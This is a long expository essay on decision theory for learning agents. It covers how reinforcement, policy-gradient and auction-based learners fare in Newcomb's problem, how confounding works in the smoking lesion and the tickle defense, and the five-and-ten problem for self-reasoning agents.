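The agent does better by cycling than by playing the even mixture, although the cycling looks like a failure and the mixture is ratifiable. Since the two players use the same probabilities, wins and losses are equally common, and one win and one loss together lower her total by 9. With the even mixture, she wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and averages −3. An ε-greedy learner with 1 per cent exploration plays the same move nearly every time at any given stage, so nearly every round is a draw and she averages about −0.09.

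Something similar can happen in Newcomb's problem, although Bell and colleagues do not work through this case. Suppose an agent one-boxes 99 per cent of the time for 1,000 mornings. Her 990 mornings of one-boxing average 9.9, and her ten of two-boxing average 14.9. From then on she takes whichever choice has the higher overall average, still exploring 1 per cent of the time. She switches to two-boxing, the predictor's copy of her switches too, and two-boxing now pays only about 5.1. After eleven such mornings, the overall average for two-boxing has fallen to 9.8, so she goes back to one-boxing. Later, an exploratory morning of two-boxing may push that average above 9.9 again, but another morning or so of deliberate two-boxing brings it back down.

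This learner one-boxes about 98 per cent of the time and earns about 9.9 a morning. Her long memory helps because her record of two-boxing now includes mornings when the predictor expected it. If she had started the trial as a habitual two-boxer, one-boxing would have averaged 0.1 and two-boxing 5.1, and she would have had no reason to change. By the theorem, such a learner can settle only on two-boxing, but she may earn nearly the maximum by never settling.

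### Adjusting the policy directly

A learner can also adjust the probabilities in her policy directly, without using action values. A policy-gradient learner estimates how her expected reward would change if she made each act slightly more likely, then moves her policy a small step in the direction that looks better. Bell and colleagues left these learners for later work. One might expect them to do well in Newcomb's problem, since they try to improve the policy itself. A policy that one-boxes with probability p is worth 5 + 5p, so the true slope is +5, and a learner who followed it would end up always one-boxing.

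The standard estimate points the other way. The following calculation comes from no published source, but it needs only a few lines. After each act, the learner multiplies the reward by the rate at which the logarithm of that act's probability changes with p. This rate is 1/p for one-boxing and −1/(1 − p) for two-boxing. On average, her estimate of the slope is therefore

p × (1/p) × 10p + (1 − p) × (−1/(1 − p)) × (5 + 10p) = 10p − (5 + 10p) = −5

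She will keep lowering p until she always two-boxes. If she instead adjusts another number that determines p, as many such learners do, both slopes are multiplied by the same positive factor, so they still have opposite signs.

Suppose she raises p by 0.01. She then gives up the 5 in the transparent box on one more morning in a hundred, so she loses an average of 0.05 a morning. But the opaque box is also full on one more morning in a hundred, so she gains an average of 0.10. The standard formula counts only the loss, because it assumes that the rewards for each act stay the same when the policy changes. It therefore gives a slope of −5. Adding the missing gain of 10 per unit of p gives the true slope, +5.

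Later work on these learners mostly uses different terms. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies environments that change in response to the policy an agent deploys. It calls a policy performatively stable if it is the best response to the environment it produces, and performatively optimal if it gets the most reward once the environment has responded. Stable policies correspond to ratifiable ones. In Bell and colleagues' Newcomb case, always two-boxing is stable and always one-boxing is optimal. Mandal and colleagues proved that a learner that repeatedly takes gradient steps against the current environment converges to a stable policy, provided that the environment responds weakly enough and the learner's objective includes a large enough penalty, which keeps the steps small. Like the standard estimate, this kind of learner leaves out how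 changing its policy would change the environment.

*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the missing terms. Its formula adds two terms to the standard estimate, one for how rewards change with the policy and one for how the chances of moving between situations change with it. Newcomb's problem has only one situation, so only the reward term matters, and it supplies the +10. In a simulated grid world, the paper's learner reached an average return of about 18 over 20 runs of 1,000 steps each, while a learner designed to find stable policies stayed near 0.

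But to calculate the extra terms, the learner needs a model of how the environment responds, because she cannot work out from her rewards under one policy how they would change under another. The guarantee is also weak, so the experiment is better evidence for the method than the proof is. Even in the class of environments where Basu and colleagues prove their strongest result, their learner may fall short of the optimum by half the difference between the highest and lowest conceivable total rewards.

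A learner who has no such model can compare whole policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) estimates the slope by comparing the total rewards of slightly different policies. In the Newcomb case, the learner might one-box 55 per cent of the time for a while and then 45 per cent. Her averages would be about 7.75 and 7.25, a difference of 0.5 for a change of 0.1 in p, which gives the correct slope of +5. But single rewards range from 0 to 15, so she would need roughly 1,000 mornings with each policy to distinguish a difference of 0.5 from chance.

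Chen and Huang proved that their learner approaches the optimal policy if the environment responds smoothly, every situation comes up often enough, and a bonus for acting randomly is large enough to outweigh the environment's response. The bonus changes which policy is optimal. In the Newcomb case, the optimal policy is to one-box 99.3 per cent of the time if the bonus has a weight of 1, but only 73 per cent of the time if it has a weight of 5.

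Bell and colleagues suggest another approach, learning a function that predicts the expected reward of any policy. In principle this avoids the problem, because the learner can look up the value of always one-boxing directly, but they leave open how practical it would be. Aryal and colleagues built an agent that scores whole policies in this way and tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1 and a predictor of adjustable accuracy. It one-boxed whenever the accuracy was above 0.55, which is the best policy. But the agent had the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so the test shows the benefit of scoring policies but does not show that an agent can learn the scores.

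One could also drop the requirement that the learner settle on a single policy. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners who end up with a mixture of policies and draw one at the start of each episode. Such a learner succeeds if no fixed policy would have earned more in the environments the mixture produced. This comparison ignores the environment that the fixed policy would have produced itself. In the Newcomb case, always two-boxing would therefore have earned more than the learner by five times her average probability of one-boxing, so a mixture meets the standard only if she almost never one-boxes.

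In Mandal's model, the environment responds to the policy that the learner draws, not to the mixture as a whole. An agent in Damascus might toss a coin to choose between the policies of always staying and always fleeing. If Death can read the policy she has drawn, she dies every time. She has an even chance of surviving only if she tosses the coin after Death makes his forecast.

### Foreseeing the act or only the policy

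People in online debates about decision theory have claimed that any reinforcement learner will end up one-boxing in a repeated Newcomb's problem because one-boxing gets it the money. The claim fits Vanessa Kosoy's argument, made in a comment on *Formalising decision theory is hard*, that it is a mistake to separate learning a model of the world from using that model to choose. It also fits Oesterheld's result that repeating actions that were rewarded leads to EDT. But it seems to contradict Bell and colleagues' theorem.

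The claim is right about some learners and predictors, depending on whether the predictor foresees the act or only the policy, and whether the learner credits her rewards to acts or policies.

| | Learner credits acts | Learner credits policies |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor foresees the act | One-boxes | One-boxes |
| Predictor foresees only the policy | Two-boxes, if she keeps exploring and settles | One-boxes |

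The table assumes that the predictor is accurate enough and that the learner tries each alternative often enough to judge it. In most versions of Newcomb's problem the predictor foresees the act, but in Bell and colleagues' version it foresees the probability of each act. They think this is more realistic for artificial agents, which can choose at least pseudo-randomly, while anyone who has their source code can work out the probabilities.

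With the prizes of 5 and 10, one-boxing yields 10 and two-boxing yields 5 if the predictor always foresees the act. A policy of one-boxing with probability p then yields an average of 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p, which for every p is the same as when the predictor foresees only the policy. A learner who compares policies therefore cannot tell the two versions apart by their average rewards. But a learner who compares acts sees one-boxing ahead by 5 when the predictor foresees the act and behind by 5 when the predictor foresees only the policy.

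There are cases in between. Suppose the predictor foresees the actual act on a share s of mornings and goes by the policy on the rest. The average rewards become:

one-boxing: 10s + 10(1 − s)p

two-boxing: 5 + 10(1 − s)p

One-boxing now looks better if 10s is greater than 5, that is, if the predictor foresees more than half of the acts. The policy as a whole still earns 5 + 5p, whatever s is. With the original prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, the condition is that 1,000,000s is greater than 1,000, so a learner who compares acts will favor one-boxing as long as the predictor foresees more than one act in a thousand. Her estimates would have to be very precise to show so small an advantage, but a predictor who can read people at all probably does much better than that. The theorem matters more when the prizes are closer in size, or when nobody can foresee the agent's random choices.

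For a computer program, s may depend on whether the predictor has the seed, the starting value from which programs usually calculate their "random" choices. A predictor who has the program can work out the probability of each act, but needs the seed to work out today's act exactly. A programmer could therefore turn a learner that one-boxes into one that two-boxes by keeping the seed secret, without changing how it learns.

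Exploration also complicates learning, because a predictor who knows the agent's policy knows how often she explores. In an ordinary problem, exploring lowers her reward only on the mornings when she does it. But if she two-boxes at random on one morning in ten, Bell and colleagues' predictor leaves the opaque box empty on one morning in ten, and her average for one-boxing falls from 10 to 9. A stricter predictor might fill the box only for agents who one-box at least 95 per cent of the time. Her exploration would then keep the box empty every morning, removing the reward she was trying to measure.

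Exploring one act at a time also doesn't show an agent what to do habitually. When a habitual one-boxer randomly takes both boxes, she learns what two-boxing pays when the predictor did not expect it. The self-driving car that picked its driving style at random each day had the same problem. To learn the value of a habit, the agent has to keep it up long enough for the predictor to take it into account, and then credit the results to the habit.

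## What a record of rewards leaves out

An agent can also learn from other people's records, and these can mislead her even if nobody predicts what she will do. Suppose a new doctor takes over a hospital ward and must decide which patients should get a certain drug. Her predecessors left her these figures (invented for this example) on 200 patients with the same disease:

| Patients | Treated | Died | Untreated | Died |
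|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 41 (41%) | 100 | 22 (22%) |

Treated patients died less often than untreated ones in both the severe and the mild group. Yet across the whole ward, 41 per cent of treated patients died, compared with only 22 per cent of untreated ones, because the earlier doctors gave the drug mostly to severe patients, who were more likely to die anyway. Severity is a confounder here, because it influences both the treatment and the outcome. If the new doctor looks only at the bottom row and repeats the choice that was followed by better results, she will withhold a useful drug.

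She can correct for this by asking what would happen if all 200 patients got the drug, and what would happen if none did. Half of them are severe, so the death rates would be:

everyone treated: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5%

nobody treated: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%

In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, the 27.5 per cent is P(death | do(treat)) and the 41 per cent is P(death | treat). The "do" means that somebody sets the treatment from outside, so it no longer depends on its usual causes, in this case the earlier doctors' judgment of how ill each patient was.

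She could not have made this correction from the bottom row alone. If the earlier doctors had tossed a coin to decide who got the drug, 41 and 22 per cent would have been good estimates of its effect, and the drug would be killing people. Data on more patients would not help her tell whether they had, because a ward of any size could produce the same two percentages either way.

### Which past cases are similar?

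People in online forums have argued over whether examples like this refute EDT. Critics argue that an EDT agent would leave the patient untreated, because treated patients in the hospital's records are more likely to die. They say anyone who corrects for severity is using causal knowledge and has switched to CDT, even if she still calls it EDT.

Defenders reply that EDT requires her to use the probability that this patient will die if she treats him, given everything she knows, and not the figures in the bottom row. If she has examined him and found a severe case, she compares a 50 per cent chance of death with the drug to 70 per cent without it. If she has no idea how ill he is, her decision to treat him cannot be a sign of how ill he is, so she puts the chance of a severe case at one half whether or not she treats him, and compares 27.5 per cent with 40. She gives him the drug in both cases.

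To take another example, people who throw away expensive watches are probably richer than average, but someone who throws away her own watch should not expect to find more money in her account. She knows why she did it, so she is not a random member of that group.

This is an argument against crude averaging, not against EDT, as the defenders say. But the critics are right that the doctor needs more than the death rates. She could treat her own decision as uninformative about severity only because she knew how her predecessors had made theirs.

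Both sides have to decide which past cases count as similar to the present one, which philosophers call the reference class problem. A broad class, such as all patients, mixes together people with very different prospects, but if the doctor uses a narrow one, she soon runs out of cases. Twenty yes-or-no features can distinguish more than a million kinds of patient, and her predecessors saw only 200 patients. She has to ignore most features, and might reasonably keep age and drop the day of the week. She also has to consider why her predecessors acted as they did. Prescribing the drug because of alarming test results is different evidence about a patient than prescribing it because the pharmacy had plenty.

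### The smoking lesion

Philosophers usually discuss confounding through an imaginary case called the smoking lesion. In this case smoking is harmless, but a lesion (in some versions, a gene) causes both cancer and a liking for smoking. An agent who would enjoy smoking must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in a group of 1,000 people, 80 of the 400 smokers got cancer (20 per cent) and 50 of the 600 non-smokers did (8.3 per cent). Smoking is worth 1 to the agent and cancer −100. If she plugs the two rates into the formula for EDT, smoking comes to 1 − 20 = −19 and abstaining to −8.3, so she abstains. Under CDT, her chance of cancer is 13 per cent whatever she does, because smoking has no effect on it. Smoking then comes to 1 − 13 = −12 and abstaining to −13, so she smokes. The difference of 1 is the pleasure of smoking,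 which plays the same role as the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem.

In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) calls the calculation that favors abstaining "naive" EDT and regards its advice as irrational. Many people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem agree that she should smoke, so critics of EDT often use the case. FDT also recommends smoking, since nobody is running or predicting her decision procedure.

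A forum post titled *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* argues that naive EDT is both the simplest decision theory and the best, and questions whether the smoking lesion would count against it even if smoking were harmless. One reason is that naive EDT agents who did not know their genes would all abstain, so smoking would have no correlation with the gene in a population of them. The correlation in the data must come from people who chose in some other way, and it is unclear why an EDT agent should apply it to herself.

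This argument assumes that all the agents like smoking about equally. With the figures above, a naive EDT agent would smoke if she valued smoking at more than 11.7. If the gene makes people enjoy smoking more, agents who smoke will have the gene more often than those who don't, and the correlation will return. But it will return because the gene affects a desire, which the agent may be able to notice in herself.

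### Experiments

The doctor can avoid confounding by running an experiment. If she tosses a coin to decide whether each new patient gets the drug, severe cases will be about equally common in both groups, and the death rates will approach 27.5 and 40 per cent. She does not need to record severity or even suspect that it matters. A learner that chooses its acts truly at random gets the same protection. But if the doctor ignores the coin whenever a patient looks very ill, the confounding returns.

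To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference in an experiment by the usual statistical standard, she would need about 220 patients in each group. About 27 more of the untreated patients would die than if they had received the drug. She could reduce the number of extra deaths by treating more patients as the results came in, but she could not avoid them altogether. In the smoking lesion problem, a single agent can't run the experiment at all, because she has one life and the cancer comes decades later.

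A randomized trial measures the effect of an act, which is what a CDT agent bases its choice on. Evidentialists accept the results of medical trials, but they can object to a similar trial in Newcomb's problem. Choosing by a coin flip that the predictor cannot foresee would remove the correlation between choice and prediction, while an agent that deliberates may be much easier to predict.

### The tickle defense

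The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT by arguing that an agent who knows her own motives has already allowed for the common cause. Suppose the gene makes people smoke only by giving them a craving, or "tickle". Here are the same 1,000 people, sorted by whether they had it:

| | Smokers | Got cancer | Non-smokers | Got cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 300 | 75 (25%) | 100 | 25 (25%) |
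| No craving | 100 | 5 (5%) | 500 | 25 (5%) |
| All | 400 | 80 (20%) | 600 | 50 (8.3%) |

Once an agent feels the craving, smoking gives her no further evidence about her risk of cancer. The risk is 25 per cent whether or not she smokes, so smoking comes to −24 and abstaining to −25. Without the craving, the figures are −4 and −5. She therefore smokes in both cases under EDT, as she would under CDT. Vassend points out that this amounts to conditioning on a confounder. The craving lies on the causal path from the gene to smoking, so holding it fixed has the same effect as holding the gene fixed. The doctor did much the same when she sorted her patients by severity.

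A learner can use this defense only if it records its own motives as well as its acts and their results.

Not every common cause produces a craving, so Eells needed a more general idea, the metatickle, which is a fact about the agent's own beliefs and desires. Huttegger (2023) sets out the argument in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Eells assumed that a common cause can affect a rational person's choice only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If she accepts this and knows what her beliefs and desires are, she learns nothing more about the cause from the act.

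The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. Some feature of the agent's mind led to both the forecast and her choice. Once she knows about that feature, her choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains, so by EDT she should take both boxes. The general form of the defense therefore suits evidentialists who want to agree with CDT, but not those who like EDT because it recommends one-boxing.

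In a passage Huttegger quotes, David Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent could not face a Newcomb problem if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise partly rational agents. Something besides beliefs and desires may influence these agents' choices, or they may not know how strong their desires are until they act. Huttegger replies that CDT also makes heavy demands, since its users must weigh every possibility about what causes what. He prefers to compare the best version of each theory and ask separately who can follow it.

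### Thinking it over

Eells's argument also doesn't explain how the agent comes to know her own mind. She presumably does so by thinking about the decision, and her opinion of what she will do may change as she thinks. Brian Skyrms modeled this process and found that it need not end in two-boxing, even if Eells was right about self-knowledge.

In Skyrms's model, as Huttegger describes it, the agent becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher expected utility. Let D be the probability that the box is full given that she one-boxes, minus the probability that it is full given that she two-boxes. With the standard prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected utility under EDT when 1,000,000 × D exceeds 1,000, that is, when D is above 0.001. If D stayed at 0.8, she would become more and more confident that she will one-box. To capture Eells's idea, Skyrms assumed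 that D shrinks towards zero as she becomes certain of either choice.

Suppose D is 3.2x(1 − x), where x is her probability of two-boxing. When x is 0.5, D is 0.8 and she moves towards one-boxing. When x has fallen to about 0.0003, D is 0.001 and the two acts tie. If x fell any further, two-boxing would look better and she would move back, so she stays about 99.97 per cent sure that she will one-box. She ends up two-boxing only if she started out at least that confident that she would two-box.

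Eells responded by adding an urgency to act, which makes the agent avoid indecision as time runs out. Huttegger objects that this urgency is not part of the agent's preferences, so Eells had proposed a new decision theory.

Huttegger's solution is to let her keep thinking. When the two acts tie in Skyrms's model, D is still above zero, so she could still learn something relevant by examining her motives. Huttegger therefore assumes that D keeps shrinking as she reflects, however sure she is about what she will do, and that it stays at zero once it gets there. If D starts at 0.8 and halves with each round of reflection, one-boxing looks better for the first nine rounds. After the tenth, D is below 0.001 and she starts to move towards two-boxing. Huttegger shows that under these assumptions she becomes certain to two-box from almost any starting point. The model doesn't determine what she will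 then believe about the opaque box, but with a further assumption she becomes certain that it is empty.

Huttegger says himself that his conclusion is modest. He claims only that EDT and CDT agree more widely than people had thought. The conclusion depends on reflection removing all, or nearly all, of the correlation, which may not happen if the agent thinks the predictor knows things about her that she cannot discover by introspection. She then believes that something other than her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she endorses is affecting her choice. In Huttegger's terms, she does not see herself as acting with integrity, and EDT and CDT can still disagree for her.

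The exception applies in many cases. With the standard prizes, an EDT agent will still take one box if D levels off above 0.001. So the predictor only needs to know her slightly better than she knows herself, and a predictor that has scanned her brain probably does.

### When it is best to do nothing

Vassend argues that conditioning on confounders does not always reproduce causal reasoning, and the argument does not need a predictor or a common cause. In the example, someone who knows nothing about repairs has a computer that freezes about once every three weeks. She should leave it alone, because that will not change the computer's chance of working, while tinkering will probably lower it.

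Vassend shows that these two reasons do not fit together in the usual framework of EDT. Suppose the chance of a week without a freeze is two thirds if she leaves the computer alone and one third if she tinkers. If she gives herself a one-in-five chance of tinkering, her overall probability of a good week is

0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6

But then leaving the computer alone raises the probability of a good week from 0.6 to about 0.67, even though she does nothing to it. The overall probability is an average over all her possible acts, so if one act matches the average, the others can't all be below it.

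Under the version of CDT that Vassend favors, the agent starts with a causal model of the computer and treats each act as an operation on that model. Doing nothing leaves the model unchanged, so the probability stays at two thirds, while tinkering changes the model and lowers the probability.

The proof has a gap, because it works only if she gives tinkering some positive probability. Vassend requires only that her beliefs fit some assignment of probabilities to her acts. Her beliefs fit an assignment on which she is certain to leave the computer alone, and in that case both reasons can be true.

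An EDT agent who is less certain also has a simple reply. She got the figure of two thirds from weeks in which she left the computer alone, so she can use it as the probability of a good week given that she leaves it alone again. Her overall probability drops to 0.6, and she still makes the right choice. Vassend considers a reply along these lines and objects that it makes the agent's opinion of the computer depend on guesses about her own behavior. That is awkward, but she only has to compare the acts to make her choice.

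A variation on Vassend's formal example shows what the causal model adds. A boiler runs well only if a valve is open at high pressure and closed at low pressure. Each pressure occurs half the time, and a regulator sets the valve correctly 95 per cent of the time. According to the boiler's log, it ran well 95 per cent of the time when the valve was open. But if somebody holds the valve open, the boiler will run well only half the time, because the regulator can no longer match the valve to the pressure. An operator who sorts the log by pressure can work out that the boiler would also run well half the time if the valve were held shut. But leaving the regulator in control is not a valve position, so to evaluate that option she also has to know that it keeps the mechanism intact.

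Vassend argues more broadly that an EDT agent can match any verdict of CDT if she is free to choose her conditional probabilities. In the smoking lesion, she could set her probability of cancer given smoking equal to the probability of cancer if somebody made her smoke. But to find that number she has to reason about causes, which is the same complaint that critics made on the forums. An evidentialist who wants to keep EDT distinct from CDT has to explain which probabilities she can justify without causal reasoning.

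### Building in causal knowledge

Even the hospital's full table does not show whether the drug works. Suppose the earlier doctors had assigned it by tossing a coin, and "severe" and "mild" described each patient's condition a week after treatment. The numbers could all be the same, but the drug would be doing harm, since 80 of the 100 treated patients became severe cases, compared with 20 of the untreated. The right comparison would be between the overall rates, 41 per cent for treated patients and 22 per cent for untreated. A doctor who compared patients of equal severity would wrongly conclude that the drug helped, because she would be ignoring the harm it did by making more patients severely ill.

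To decide whether to sort by severity, she has to know whether severity influenced the treatment or the treatment influenced severity. The dates in the patients' notes may tell her which came first. She also has to assume that her predecessors did not also rely on some unrecorded factor that affected the outcome. If they also favored patients who looked frail, sorting by severity would remove only part of the confounding.

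If she can make both assumptions, she can work out the 27.5 and 40 per cent from the old records, without a new trial or the deaths it would cause. This is the main argument for giving a learner some causal knowledge in advance. The learner can get more out of the same experience, and where nobody can experiment, it may have no other way to learn what its acts do. But more data of the same kind will not correct a false assumption. If the doctor is wrong about when severity was recorded, records from a million more patients will only make her more confident in a harmful drug, while a randomised trial would reveal the mistake.

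A learner with built-in causal knowledge can still follow EDT. It can use that knowledge to work out that treating a patient is not evidence that the patient is severely ill, and still take only one box in Newcomb's problem. A designer who wants it to take both boxes also has to build in CDT's way of comparing acts.

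## Testing rival hypotheses by whether they keep their promises

A designer can also leave causes out and build in only a standard for judging advice. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that makes a series of decisions and gets a reward between 0 and 1 for each. In every round, each of many hypotheses recommends an act and promises a reward for it. A hypothesis can be any program that runs fast enough, and it need not contain a model of the world or any reason why its advice should work.

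They wanted a standard that a real computer could meet. The usual theory of expected utility assumes that an agent knows everything that follows logically from what she already knows. Suppose she can have 0.6 for certain, or a bet that pays 1 if some extremely remote binary digit of π is a 1 and otherwise pays nothing. Under the usual theory, she should calculate the digit, even if no computer could finish the calculation. In that case, it seems sensible to treat the digit like a coin toss and take the 0.6.

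The same assumption can also lead to a contradiction. Suppose a safe option pays 0.5, and a risky option pays 1 if the agent's own program would choose the safe option here, and nothing otherwise. If she knows she will choose the safe option, the risky one is better, and if she knows she will choose the risky option, the safe one is better. So no agent can always know her own choice and always make the best one.

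### Two requirements

In each round, the agent estimates the reward it will get from its own choice. Oesterheld and colleagues allow the agent to overestimate in some rounds, but require that its average overestimate not stay above zero in the long run.

They also require evidence against any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects. If it does so in infinitely many rounds, the agent must go on testing it, by doing what it recommends, and the tests must go badly. The record of a hypothesis is

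record = sum over its tests of (reward − promise)

and this sum has to fall without limit.

Either requirement would be easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and if it always estimates 1, no hypothesis can promise more. Meeting both is demanding. If a hypothesis promises 0.8 and delivers it on every test, its record stays at zero, so the agent cannot keep estimating less than 0.8. Because the agent must not overestimate either, it has to earn at least 0.8 on average.

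The promises correct a weakness in the law of effect. Suppose the agent receives whichever number it picks, from 0.2 and 0.4 in odd rounds and from 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. One policy always picks the larger number and another always picks the smaller. If the agent tries the first policy only in odd rounds and the second only in even rounds, their averages are 0.4 and 0.6, and the worse policy looks better. Testing at random would remove this bias, but Oesterheld and colleagues did not want rationality to depend on having a source of randomness. With promises, each hypothesis is tested against the reward it promised for that particular round. "Pick the larger number" can promise 0.9 in even rounds and deliver it, so the agent cannot settle for 0.6.

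### An auction in Newcomb's problem

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent does what the highest bidder recommends and takes the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the total it receives grows without limit.

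In one version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 0.2 and the opaque box holds either 0.8 or nothing. The predictor always foresees what the agent does, even when the agent acts only as a test. One hypothesis recommends one-boxing and promises 0.8. Its rival recommends two-boxing and promises 1, which assumes that the opaque box is full regardless of the choice. Both hypotheses start with a wealth of 1 and receive an allowance of 0.1/n in round n.

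| Round | Bid for one-boxing | Bid for two-boxing | Act | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | Both boxes | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | One box | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.35 | One box | 0.8 |
| 228 | 0.8 | 0.8004 | Both boxes | 0.2 |
| 229 | 0.8 | 0.2004 | One box | 0.8 |

The two-boxing hypothesis wins the first auction, pays 1 and gets back 0.2. It then builds up money from its allowance until round 228, when it can just outbid the one-boxing hypothesis, and it again loses most of its money. Its next win comes at about round 92,000, and each later gap is about 400 times as long as the one before. Every test lowers its record by 0.8, so the record falls without limit, as the standard requires. The one-boxing hypothesis pays 0.8 and gets back 0.8 every time it wins. The agent ends up one-boxing in nearly every round.

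The auction also prevents the agent's total overestimate from ever exceeding the hypotheses' starting wealth plus their allowances. By round 92,000 this limit is about 4.4, or 0.00005 a round.

If the list of hypotheses is endless, those further down can get smaller allowances and join later, so the agent only has to run a finite number of them at any time. It still needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses, which Oesterheld and colleagues prove is unavoidable. Without that extra power, some hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

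The result changes if the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's choice the day before, as in the case that misled the agent with the notebook. Two-boxing then earns 1 after a day of one-boxing and 0.2 after a day of two-boxing. A hypothesis that recommends two-boxing and promises these amounts never breaks a promise. To match it in the long run, the agent must two-box almost every day, which earns 0.2 a day, although steady one-boxing would earn 0.8. The standard is myopic, meaning it counts only the current round's reward, so the agent doesn't learn to one-box today so that tomorrow's box will be full.

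### What the standard guarantees

The main guarantee is that if an option pays at least L whenever the agent takes it, and an efficient program can identify that option and calculate L, then the agent's average reward will be at least L in the long run. The agent therefore learns to one-box when the predictor never errs, and to take the safe 0.5 when the risky option depends on the agent's own program.

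A similar result covers lotteries, which are options whose payoffs are independent random draws. If an efficient program can calculate a lottery's average payoff, the agent will earn at least that average in the long run. With a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, one-boxing averages 0.72 and two-boxing 0.28. A hypothesis that promises 0.8 for one-boxing would slowly go broke, and one that promises just under 0.72 would replace it.

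Oesterheld and colleagues extend the result to non-random payoffs that the agent cannot predict any better than random ones. If the distant binary digits of π are this unpredictable, an agent that repeatedly chooses between a fixed sum and a payoff equal to one of those digits will learn to take the digit when the sum is below 0.5 and the sum when it is above 0.5.

All these guarantees hold only in the limit. They don't determine how long the agent will take to learn or how it should spend ten hours of computing on a single hard problem.

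Many learning theorists instead ask for a learner whose average regret shrinks to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues object that meeting this standard can mean getting less reward. In one of their examples, an agent takes option A with probability p and option B otherwise. A gives a reward of 0.25 + p/2, and B always gives p/4 more than A. Always taking A yields 0.75, and always taking B yields 0.25. But if regret compares the agent's reward with what the better option would have given at the same p, it equals p²/4, which is 0.25 for always taking A and zero for always taking B.

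This is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that foresees only the policy. Learners that value single acts can settle only on two-boxing in this case. The auction does better because it doesn't randomize. Its p is either 0 or 1 in each round, so A yields 0.75 whenever the agent takes it, and the guarantee applies. An agent that randomized could count on only 0.25 from A.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when two such agents play each other, each will average at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself with a fixed act whatever the other does. Almost any outcome above that minimum is possible. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma pays each player 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0.1. The maximin payoff is 0.4, since a defector never gets less. Some pairs of agents that meet the standard will nearly always cooperate,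 while others will earn barely more than 0.4 each.

The proof constructs a cooperative pair. Both agents estimate 0.6 in every round, and in 95 per cent of rounds they cooperate and test nothing. In the remaining rounds, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.6 while the other defects. The hypothesis "Defect, and get 1" therefore earns 0.4 on every test and fails. The pair shows that the standard permits cooperation, but it works only because each agent's tests coincide with the other's defections. The proof gives no reason to think that two auction agents would arrange this by themselves. Oesterheld and colleagues also leave open whether the frequencies of play match the equilibria of ordinary game theory.

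### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that must test hypotheses promising high rewards learns how much its alternatives yield. If it reasons about itself instead, it can get even a very simple choice wrong. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem, in which a program designed to get as much money as possible can take either $5 or $10.

The program has access to its own code and the code that determines its payoff. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0".

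If P had a proof, the program would find it and take the five. The first half of P would then be true, because the five pays $5. The second half would also be true, because the program would not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the program can prove this itself. By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. So P has a proof, and if the program searches for long enough, it will find the proof and take the five.

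An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem. If it is certain that it will take the five, its expected payoff given that it takes the ten is undefined, because calculating it means dividing zero by zero. A little uncertainty makes the payoff defined, but doesn't make it a sensible basis for choosing. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always turns left because it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would probably come to harm. The agent's estimate for turning right may be accurate, but it isn't a reason to avoid deliberately turning right.

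### Acts that the agent never takes

Experience does not automatically correct such mistakes, as *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows for agents that rely on a logical inductor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) defines a logical inductor as a program that keeps revising its probabilities for logical statements so that no efficient trading strategy could reliably make money by treating them as prices. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes how to build one by pooling more and more simulated traders and setting prices at which the pool cannot profit.

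Garrabrant's first obstacle is that nobody observes what an agent would have received for an act it didn't take. Suppose one trader in the five-and-ten problem starts with most of the money. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the five and less than $5 if it takes the ten. Each bet is void if the agent doesn't take that option. The agent trusts the resulting prices and takes the five. The trader's bet on the five was accurate and its bet on the ten is void, so it loses no money. It can make the same bets the next day, and the agent may keep taking the five forever.

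The auction prevents this. With rewards scaled to 0.5 and 1, the hypothesis "take the ten, and get 1" promises more than the agent expects, so the agent has to test it and gets the promised reward. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, a forum post, credits Oesterheld with solving the first obstacle this way.

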